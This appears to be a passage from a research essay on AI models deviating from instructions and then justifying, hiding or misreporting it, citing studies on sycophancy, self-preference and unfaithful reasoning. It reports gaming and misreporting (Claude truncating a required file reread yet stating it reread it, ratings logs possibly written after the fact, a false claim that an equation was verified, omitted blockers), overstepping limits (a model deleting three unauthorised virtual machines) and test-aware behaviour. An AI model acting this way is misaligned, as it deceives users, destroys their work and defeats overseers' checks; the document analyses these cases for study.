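The attempt closest to a claim of equivalence used OpenAI's Sol model. The commenter presented the challenge as a programming task and got ten words, then 40, then 350, with a file recording each decision. By the commenter's account, Sol appears to have treated the instructions as a request to draft a story, look for a better word at each position, and rewrite the story from that point whenever it found one. The commenter accepted this as equivalent.

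Sol's procedure matches the one the user asked for if Sol redrafts the rest of the story after each change. The next word of the draft is then one candidate that follows from the words already chosen, and the proposed replacement is the other. But if Sol keeps the old draft, it has fixed the plot before the first rating, and the ratings can only change individual words.

The log that the commenter posted lists two candidates for each of the 400 words. Reading only the first candidate in each pair produces a complete and fluent story:

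| First candidates, read in order | Finished story |
|---|---|
| "one survivor crawled from the surf" | "one mariner crawled through black surf" |
| "They were not red as tavern tales had promised" | "They shone not crimson, as tavern tales had promised" |
| "The stair twisted like a struck serpent" | "The stair writhed like a wounded serpent" |
| "The mariner staggered but kept his grip" | "The mariner reeled yet kept his grip" |

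This strongly suggests that Sol was working from a draft. The second candidate won at only 59 of the 400 steps, and most of those changes swapped near-synonyms or small words, such as "ascend" for "climb" and "yet" for "but". None of them changed what happens in the story. The tenth, fiftieth and four-hundredth words, where batches ended, also each completed a sentence.

The log contains a little evidence of redrafting. Sol chose "coffer" over "casket" near the beginning, and the first candidate in later sentences is already "coffer". But a new batch had started by then, so Sol may just have written a fresh draft that matched the text so far. Since nearly every replacement fitted the existing sentence, the log rarely shows what Sol would have done with a word that didn't fit.

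Offering synonyms breaks no rule, because the procedure allows any two words that might fit. But it defeats the purpose, which was to push the model away from the sentences it would normally write. The commenter's argument for equivalence therefore fits the wording of the request but not what the user wanted from it.

The commenter also suspected Sol of adjusting the ratings so that the second candidate won less often, and did count that as cheating. The low win rate alone doesn't show this, because a word from a fluent draft should usually beat a substitute. But the ratings look unreliable. "Mariner" scored 91 and 68 the first time it won and 78 and 86 the next, which switches the author it supposedly resembles more. In another entry, the losing candidate is "null", a programmer's term for a missing value, yet it scored 88 and 68. Sol may have offered "None", which would fit the sentence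 and which some software converts to a missing value.

### Why neither log proves how the words were chosen

At every step in Sol's log, the chosen word has the higher total. This is weak evidence that Sol used the totals to choose, since a model that has already chosen a word can give it the higher total. A log invented after the choices can be identical to one written during them, and in both cases the same model writes the words, the ratings and the account of how it used the ratings.

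Claude's test for strawmen has the same weakness. A model that knows about the test can make its rejected alternatives look plausible, and Claude had reason to expect suspicion because it had read in its prompt that ChatGPT couldn't do the task without cheating. An honest log will also contain some weak alternatives, since often only one small word fits. Sol's log has many, such as "neither" as an alternative to "no" in "You bear no mark of Aramon".

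Checking the story against the log doesn't settle the matter either. The entries Claude cites in its commentary do match the story, whose 31st word is "crept" and whose 305th is "bleeding". The story also comes to a proper ending on its 400th word. Claude may have written it in advance to the right length, or it may have chosen each word in turn and used the numbered entries as a running count to bring the last few sentences to a close.

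Inspecting a log can expose a bad fake, as it did with "teaspoons", but it can't prove that a log is genuine. Stronger evidence would come from a program outside the model's control. The program could request two candidates for each word, send them to a separate model for rating without revealing which came first, add up the scores itself, and reveal the next position only after fixing the current word. The user would then have a record of the procedure that didn't depend on the model's description of it. The model could still plan a whole sentence in advance and offer it one word at a time, but the ratings would be real and would determine the text.

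### A rules file read in part

In the other report, *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, the user kept coding rules in a file called CLAUDE2.md. To test whether Claude would follow the rules better if it saw them repeatedly, the user set up a hook, a command that the coding tool runs automatically, to order Claude at intervals to reread the file. Claude had to call the file-opening tool before doing anything else, even if the text was already in the conversation, and then output exactly "I reread CLAUDE2.md".

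The user had reached this wording by closing loopholes one at a time. The first version only told Claude to read the file. Later versions added that it must do so before anything else, then that it must do so even if it had read the file recently, and finally that it must make the tool call.

Claude called the file-reading tool each time, but began to limit how many lines it returned. Over seven readings it loaded 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, and reported that it had reread the file. The user says Claude skipped four-fifths of the file. If that describes the 30-line readings, the file had about 150 lines, so the shortest reading covered about 3% of it and all seven together, at 112 lines, came to less than one full reading.

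The change started when the hook fired twice in a row. Claude read the whole file the first time but only part of it the second. The user guesses this was because Claude had just seen the text. That would have been reasonable in that one case, but Claude kept reading only part of the file later in the conversation, when the first reading was further back and a reminder might have been useful.

When the user asked, Claude admitted the shortcut. It called the truncation "a bad habit, not a one-off" and said it had "optimized against the check". It didn't claim that a few lines were enough or that skipping the rest had saved the user time.

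The post illustrates the danger with an analogy in which a user with a deadly peanut allergy has rules banning peanuts, and Claude gives them a recipe containing peanuts. The real rules concerned coding, and nobody was at risk. The analogy suggests that Claude also broke a coding rule, but the post doesn't identify one. A commenter pointed out that the code might have been better without the full rereadings, and the reply was "Yeah that's fair."

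Other commenters thought Claude was right to give less attention to an order that came without a reason, which raises the separate question of when a model may use such discretion. The post doesn't say which Claude model was involved. One commenter recommended capturing everything the coding tool sent to the model, because the tool adds its own instructions, which could have affected the result.

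### Equivalence, literal truth and disclosure

Neither report quotes a model arguing that its substitute was equivalent to what the user asked for. In the Sol case, the commenter inferred the model's interpretation and argued for it. In the rules file case, Claude conceded that it had satisfied the check without serving the check's purpose. But each model implied equivalence by using the user's term for its work, a "log" in one case and a "reread" file in the other. An implied claim is harder to challenge than an explicit one because the user first has to discover that something changed.

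A word in a request can often be read in two ways. The rules-file post also describes asking Claude Fable 5 to write code to "handle" a rare case. The model wrote code that detected the case and raised an error. A programmer could call that handling it, but the user had wanted a fix.

In the rules-file case, Claude is partly excused by the literal wording of the order, which stated that "the tool invocations are the requirement", because Claude did invoke the tool. The sentence "I reread CLAUDE2.md" is harder to excuse. The post compares it with saying "I've written a novel" after a few chapters and accepts that it was technically true. That seems generous, because most people who heard that a colleague had reread a two-page document would think the colleague had reread all of it. Claude read only five lines, so its report was a false claim of compliance in any ordinary sense.

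The same excuse does not apply to the ChatGPT log that the LessWrong user complained about, if the user is right about how ChatGPT made it. A log records what happened, so adding ratings after writing the story makes the log false even if every sum is correct. It is less clear whether Sol's later log is false. The log is an accurate record of an unexpected method if Sol rated a draft word and an alternative and used the ratings to choose between them, but it is false if Sol chose the word first and the numbers afterward.

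Claude's disclosure in the rules-file case was better than it first appears. The line limit was visible in the record of each tool call, which is how the user could later list the seven readings. Claude left the limit out of the statement the user read, but the user had dictated that statement word for word. "I reread CLAUDE2.md" would have been the same whether Claude had read five lines or 150. An order to report the number of lines, or to quote the last rule in the file, would have been harder to satisfy with a partial reading. ChatGPT left no comparable record of when it chose its words, so the user had only the story, the log and any further answers from ChatGPT.

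After Claude read only parts of the file, the author told it not to truncate the file, explained what the rereading was for, and asked it to grade its own compliance and try again if necessary. The explanation is probably the most useful of these when repetition really is pointless, because it lets Claude skip a second reading seconds after the first and still do a full one later. Self-grading has the same limitation as the logs because both rely on the model to report its own work.

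One commenter suggested that Claude models tend to ignore instructions whose purpose they don't understand, while ChatGPT models look for a way to show that they complied with every instruction. The two reports fit that description, but one case from each company isn't enough to establish it.

A substitution can do more damage when it affects something outside the conversation. In one reported incident, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three numbered virtual machines, which are simulated computers. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted work on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost. In another, a script had been given the expected answer to an equation, but the model wrote in a research draft that the equation had been computed and verified, which it knew was untrue.

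### Obstacles missing from the report

A model can also mislead a user by not mentioning what stopped it from doing the work. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

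OpenAI treats this kind of omission as a form of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the new models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In the contents list of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI report from the month before, that heading and "Broken Search Tool" come directly after a heading on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The two headings probably name the two tests.

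*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a summary from the safety report that describes the obstacles as "known". This makes these failures different from false word counts, which can result from honest miscounting. A model that has tried to open a file and received an error has the information it needs to tell the user.

OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. So the models could report the obstacles, and at least part of the problem was that they didn't do so by default. The same model may also report obstacles more often in Codex than in a program without those instructions.

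The results may make the models look more candid than they are in ordinary use. According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that recognises a test may report more carefully during it. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he regards even unchanged scores on the other alignment tests as a decline.

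## Whether models defend their own text or yield to the user

Experiments on factual questions have found that the same model may defend its answer or yield to the user. The most closely related experiment, on fixing text that breaks writing rules, found no sign that models protect their own drafts, but it covered only simple rules.

### A first answer, visible or hidden

A model has access to its earlier answers in a conversation only while their text remains in its input. An experimenter can therefore delete an answer and ask again as if it had never been given, which is impossible with people. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure how much a model's own answer affects it when left in the conversation.

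Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then let the model change its answer. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The other model didn't exist, and the researchers wrote the advice for each condition.

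The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer. The 12% is worked out from the other figures in its column.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | almost 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The team also measured Gemma's confidence using the probabilities it gave to the two options. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without advice, the displayed answer adds no new information about the city, so the increase is a choice-supportive bias, meaning greater confidence in an answer because one has already given it.

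The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the team sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time. So it wasn't just copying the answer it saw, and the bias is much weaker when the model can easily check the answer. Gemma still kept the obvious mistake in about a quarter of trials.

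### Too much weight on disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's reaction to advice with Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal reaction. If *c* is the confidence in the first answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, then:

new confidence = *c*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

If a model is 90% confident in an answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should drop to 79% and it should keep the answer. When its answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched in that situation, and it became more likely to stay than to switch only when its initial confidence was about 96%. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss on these questions, so its disagreement should change nothing, yet Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

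On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have when its first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the ratio was about 2, after the team subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing it. Supporting advice had roughly the right effect, at 1.1 times the ideal.

In an ordinary chat the model can see its earlier replies, so both errors occur and partly cancel out. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final confidence averaged only 0.09 above the ideal if it could see its answer, and 0.30 below if the answer was hidden. A user who saw a few of these exchanges could reasonably conclude either that the model is stubborn or that it yields too easily.

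Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their answers more when the answers were visible than when they were hidden. The team couldn't measure the overreaction to criticism in o1-preview because OpenAI doesn't reveal that model's probabilities. All these models are now old.

The comparison with Bayes' rule doesn't apply to disputes about style. Advice about latitude is evidence about a fact, and a confident model may be right to ignore it. But a user who says "I asked for active voice" is the authority on what they want, so a model that gives way immediately isn't overreacting. Gemma also could reply only with a letter, so it couldn't argue for its choice.

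A related experiment is closer to the case of a model claiming that its deviation improved the text. Psychologists also use "choice-supportive bias" to mean crediting a chosen option with better qualities than it had. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the positive features that models credited to chosen and rejected options. The gap was 0.32 for GPT-4o mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3 235B and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1.

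Zhuang and colleagues attribute the gaps to training text that regularly gives favourable reasons for chosen options, which teaches a model to praise whatever it has picked. They then trained the models on 2,500 examples, including some judgements of the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. All four gaps shrank to within 0.07 of zero. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning was less reliable, halving GPT-4o mini's gap but raising Qwen's from 0.07 to 0.28.

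### Offering the author a repair

Testing whether models resist corrections to their own writing requires establishing that the corrections are right. If another model decides that, its biases affect the result. Guey and Bougault (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* by using IFEval's rules and checking program.

They had models write replies to IFEval prompts, sometimes with an instruction to rush so that more rules would be broken, and kept the drafts that broke a rule. For each draft, they generated small edits and kept one that, according to the program, fixed the broken rule without breaking another. If the user had banned commas, for example, the edit might remove the only comma.

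The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another company received the same task, draft and edit in a new conversation, with the text labeled "a draft response". Each model made the decision three times and gave a one-line reason. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the repairs and fresh readers rejected 20.4%. The authors' rate was 5.1 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points lower to 2.7 points higher, so the experiment detected no effect of authorship.

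| Author | Drafts | Author's rejection rate | Fresh reader's rejection rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

Guey and Bougault warn that they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. That is more cautious than their interval requires on whether authors resist more than readers, since sampling error alone would allow a difference of at most 2.7 points in that direction.

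The choice of readers is a bigger problem. The authors' rates barely differ, while the readers' rates range from 8.8% to 43.6%, because some models are stricter editors than others. Without Llama's 13 drafts, which went to the strictest readers, the overall difference shrinks to about −1 point. If every reader had been as lenient as those who saw GPT-4o mini's drafts, the authors would have been about 6.5 points more resistant. The strictness of some readers could therefore mask a modest tendency for models to defend their own work. Comparing each author with a fresh copy of the same model would remove differences in strictness.

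A strong tendency is harder to reconcile with the data, because the authors accepted about 85% of the repairs.

#### What the rejections looked like

The models that wrote the text rejected repairs to it 39 times. Guey and Bougault used GPT-4o mini to sort the reasons, classing 38 as objections to a flaw in the edit and one as a preference for the original. They describe these rejections as reasoned objections and not "ego".

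That distinction is less useful for style constraints, where a defence usually takes the form of a reasoned objection. One model rejected an edit to its text because it "includes the name but breaks the limerick's AABBA scheme". The user had required the name, so the model was putting the rhyme scheme ahead of the instruction and in effect claiming that its version was better. The reason may be a good one, since rhyme is a defining feature of a limerick, but a better edit would have fitted the name into the rhyme. Sorting reasons by their wording can't show whether a model found a real flaw or needed a justification for keeping its text.

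#### Simple rules and mid-sized models

The null result covers rules such as required words, capital letters, postscripts and banned commas. Guey and Bougault left out word counts because one small edit usually can't fix a wrong count. Word count is the only one of the three street-tree rules that IFEval tests.

The study used mid-sized models because the strongest ones produce too few drafts that break IFEval's rules. Stronger models may also fail for different reasons. A model that breaks a ban on commas by mistake has no reason to reject the correction, but one that breaks it because it judged the result better might.

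The experiment also began with someone offering the models a corrected version, so they didn't have to notice the breach, admit it or rewrite anything. They had not yet written a note defending the draft either. A model that has already called its passive sentences "stronger" might be less willing to change them, just as Gemma was less willing to change its answer when it could see its first one.

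The results for latitude and for repairs look inconsistent, since whether Gemma stuck to a visible answer depended on the answer being its own. The difference probably comes from how easily the model could check its work. Gemma could see a comma in the text but had no way to look up a city's latitude, so its earlier answer was one of its few clues. Gemma also usually abandoned its supposed answer in the odd-and-even test, where it could see the mistake. If this explanation is right, models should defend their text most when the user's rule needs judgement, as with a warm tone or varied sentence structure. Nobody has run the repair experiment on such rules.

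### Models as judges of their own work

A model might defend its text because it overrates its own writing. Researchers call this self-preference, and they usually study it by asking models to grade a mix of their own answers and others.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether texts followed IFEval's rules. A program supplied the right verdicts. For each judge they calculated:

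ratio = share of its own failures that it passed ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passed

A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.2. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. The table gives ratios for five judges, with 95% confidence intervals, on IFEval and on tests of whether code works.

| Judge | IFEval rules | Code tests |
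|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 (0.81 to 1.85) | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the effect was statistically clear only for Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B. This agrees fairly well with the repair experiment, which also found little or no bias on simple writing rules. GPT-5's ratio for code was 20, but 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. The ratio is probably so large because GPT-5 passed very few faulty programs by other models, which made the denominator small.

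More reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias on IFEval. A majority vote among five models from different families did, though some bias remained.

Pombal and colleagues also had models judge medical conversations against criteria written by people. No program can check these criteria, so the team compared each judge with a panel of five models. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, which fits the idea that bias grows where checking is harder. Both Llama judges, however, were tougher on their own answers than on others'.

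#### Is it bias or a shared blind spot?

A model can favour its own wrong answer when judging because the misunderstanding that caused the mistake also makes the answer look right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used other models of similar ability to estimate how much apparent self-preference came from such uncertainty about the correct answer. On a set of maths problems, uncertainty explained nearly all of the preference. For Llama 3.2 3B, the measured preference fell from 30.6% to −5.1% after adjusting for it. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, seven of eleven models still significantly favoured their own answers after the adjustment.

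The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. Yet *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with itself or a related model. It measured the difference between each judge's ratings and human ratings, then subtracted the same difference for six unrelated judges, which should remove most of the advantage that better text would get. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on which models and tasks a study includes, and "models prefer their own writing" is too broad as a general rule.

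Whether a model favors itself can also depend on which model it has been told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to pair AI systems' names with good or bad words. On its public website, GPT-4o gave "GPT" the good words about 90% of the time when the alternative was "Claude". The preference disappeared through OpenAI's developer service, where GPT-4o had not been told its identity. It returned when the researchers added a single line telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it that it was Claude.

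These associations concern names rather than texts. In an early pilot by Guey and Bougault, two models accepted 44.3% of the repairs when told a draft was their own and 43.5% when told it was another AI's. A label strongly affected Gemma's answers about latitude but had almost no effect on these decisions about commas and capitals. The pilot had only 11 drafts, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the explanation that labels matter more when a model can't check for itself.

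#### Taste as another explanation

A model could also favour its own work without identifying it as its own, because the preferences that shape its writing may also make it approve of similar text, whoever wrote it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but the model still produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. If the model rates crowded charts highly, it would probably rate its own above the designer's.

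In that round, GPT-6 Astra also ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues treat this as a setup flaw that GPT-6 Astra misread. Still, the reader gets an error presented as something valuable, just as when a model defends a deviation from instructions.

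Such a taste would have much the same practical effect as self-preference. In either case, a model asked whether its version is better than the one the user requested would tend to say yes, and the user would learn little from the answer.

### Yielding to the user

Research on sycophancy describes the opposite failure, in which a model abandons good work because a user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants. They gave the same text more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When users questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and changed it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

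Those assistants are long obsolete, but the result is still a useful warning about arguments over style. When a model drops its defence as soon as a user complains, the defence wasn't necessarily wrong, because the model might have dropped a correct one just as quickly.

Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to side with a user's counterargument when it arrived as the next message in a conversation than when they saw both positions together and had to judge between them. Rebuttals with detailed reasoning were more persuasive, even when their conclusions were wrong. A user who wants an honest opinion on two versions of a paragraph is therefore more likely to get one by putting both in a new conversation and not saying who wrote which.

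Newer evidence shows that models can hold their position when challenged. In the challenges that Alnasser and colleagues collected, models kept the original claim in most of the replies where they explicitly apologized. Models can also agree to an instruction without following it. ChatGPT, for example, repeatedly confirmed a ban on em dashes and then used them again.

Kumaran and colleagues consider whether sycophancy explains Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice. They note that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but conclude that sycophancy can't be the full explanation. They argue that a sycophantic model would overvalue agreement as well as disagreement, whereas Gemma overvalued only disagreement. That argument depends on how they define sycophancy. If it just means giving way to others, we would expect Gemma's result, because agreement doesn't require giving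 way. Their stronger objection is that a model isn't deferring to anyone when seeing its own answer makes it hold on to that answer more firmly.

### Does rewarding approval cause both?

One proposed explanation is that models both defend their text and yield to the user because training rewards approval. A confident note beneath a text impresses a reader who doesn't check it, but once the reader has objected, agreeing makes a better impression than arguing. A model trained to earn high ratings would therefore justify itself before a complaint and give way after it, with the same aim in both cases.

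There is fairly good evidence that training on human approval encourages models to agree with users. Sharma and colleagues examined the human judgements used in preference training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The case suggests that training on user approval can make a model more sycophantic, but OpenAI had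 made several changes at once and described their combined effect, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

The main evidence linking approval to self-justification is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

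The trained model's methods resemble the ways models defend text that ignores formatting and style instructions. On the reading questions, it supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Nobody had instructed it to mislead, but these arguments earned a higher reward because the judges were short of time and couldn't tell them from good ones.

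Someone who judges style without counting the words is in the same position. Wen and colleagues tested only whether answers were correct, so extending their findings to style constraints is an inference.

#### The case against a single cause

Language models learn to continue documents, and a document whose author chooses an option usually goes on to support it. This can explain why a model sticks to its own text, without any appeal to approval. Zhuang and colleagues give a similar explanation for inflated ratings of chosen options. The explanation also fits Camassa and Shiller's experiments, in which models continued the pattern of earlier replies against the user's instruction. The researchers had written those replies, so no reward had shaped them.

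The latitude experiment is also hard for the approval theory to explain. Gemma's confidence rose when it saw its own answer, even though nobody had expressed an opinion for it to agree with. Supporters of the theory can reply that human judges prefer consistent assistants, and that training has made consistency a habit that persists when nobody is judging. This is possible, but if approval explains why models yield, why they hold firm and why their confidence rises when nobody has given an opinion, the theory is hard to test unless it also predicts when each will happen.

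The results on self-preference are also evidence against the idea that rewarding approval reliably makes models favour their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, about as many of the 20 models marked their own output down as up, though presumably nearly all had some preference training.

A model may break a rule for a different reason, such as poor planning or falling back on its default style, and approval may influence only the explanation it gives afterwards. The overlong image descriptions, for example, appeared before preference training.

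On present evidence, rewarding models for approval is a good explanation for hasty agreement and a plausible one for persuasive, unchecked claims about a text. It is a weaker explanation for a model's tendency to stick with what it has already written. Kumaran and colleagues suggest running their experiment on models that have had no training on human feedback, which would show whether the tendency exists before that training. The equivalent test for style constraints would be to give the same model, before and after preference training, the same drafts with the same broken rules, and count how often it claims unprompted that the result is better.

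## Whether the stated reason is the real cause

Suppose a model says it wrote about street trees in the passive because readers care more about shade than about the city. It is claiming that the passive works better there and that it used the passive for that reason. A reader can judge the first claim by reading the paragraph, but the text doesn't show why the model used the passive. The explanation could be wrong about the cause even if the paragraph reads well.

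A language model can make a change that works and explain it incorrectly, or explain correctly and still fail. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune the settings of a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a machine can run. The models' changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. On another tuning task, where the models could observe more of what was happening, their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their changes worked.

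### Four identical pairs of stockings

A confabulation is a plausible, sincere-sounding explanation that doesn't describe the real cause of the behaviour. People produce them too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

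Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this situation don't observe the cause of their choice. They pick a plausible cause, and are right when it happens to be the real one. Another of their experiments supports this. Students read an extract from a novel, some without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. But 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. The readers' accounts of their own reactions therefore contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

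Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, also disputes the sceptical reading of the stockings experiment. It argues that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they are aware of the decision process itself. This distinction matters for theories of introspection, but a user who asks why a model broke a rule is asking about the cause.

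A model can draw on so much handbook advice that it can easily confabulate reasons for its style choices. It could write the same defence for a passive-voice paragraph that someone else wrote.

### An answer that comes before its reasoning

Researchers can look inside a model, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with a shopper. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning and an answer.

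A model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers. The team recorded the list at that final colon, before the model had written any reasoning. They averaged the lists from questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction from "no" to "yes". Their probe predicts the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the model's activity on that question lines up with this direction.

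The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages in the table are calculated from the five models' scores.

| Task | Average probe score | Range across models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
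| Judging sentences about sport | 0.910 | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

On two of the tasks, the answer was almost fully predictable before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues suggest that the probe scored lower on logic because the models work out those answers as they write. The sport results fit this explanation less well, since reasoning helped almost as much there as on logic and the probe still did well. A model may lean towards an answer at the start and still use the reasoning to decide.

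The team steered the models to test whether the direction affects the answer or only predicts it. On questions a model had answered correctly, they added a multiple of the direction to the model's internal activity at every token after the prompt, pushing it towards the wrong answer. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in a random direction.

The reasoning changed as well. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model normally stated a true premise and answered correctly. When the team pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", which supported the wrong answer. In other cases the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Some reasoning had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, especially under stronger pushes.

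The Messi example is unusually clear evidence of confabulation because the experimenters know what changed the answer. They intervened on the model, and it made up a fact that fitted the result.

The experiment has limits. The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly changed the answer directly. The models are small and old, and when the team tried a reasoning model, they predicted its answers with some success but had little success changing them. An early leaning can also still change. When the team replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, although the probe had predicted answers on that task nearly perfectly.

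No style constraint was involved either. The closest equivalent for style would be to predict, before a model starts writing, whether its paragraph will break an active-voice rule, and then read its explanation of the result.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Models also rationalise when nobody has altered their internal activity. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first released in 2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of questions in which "yes" to one meant "no" to the other.

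One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 replies. In the example the study prints, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 replies, although the correct answer was yes. This time it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade someone who saw only one of the questions.

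Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as rationalisation only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that kind of question. By this measure, GPT-4o mini rationalised on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs).

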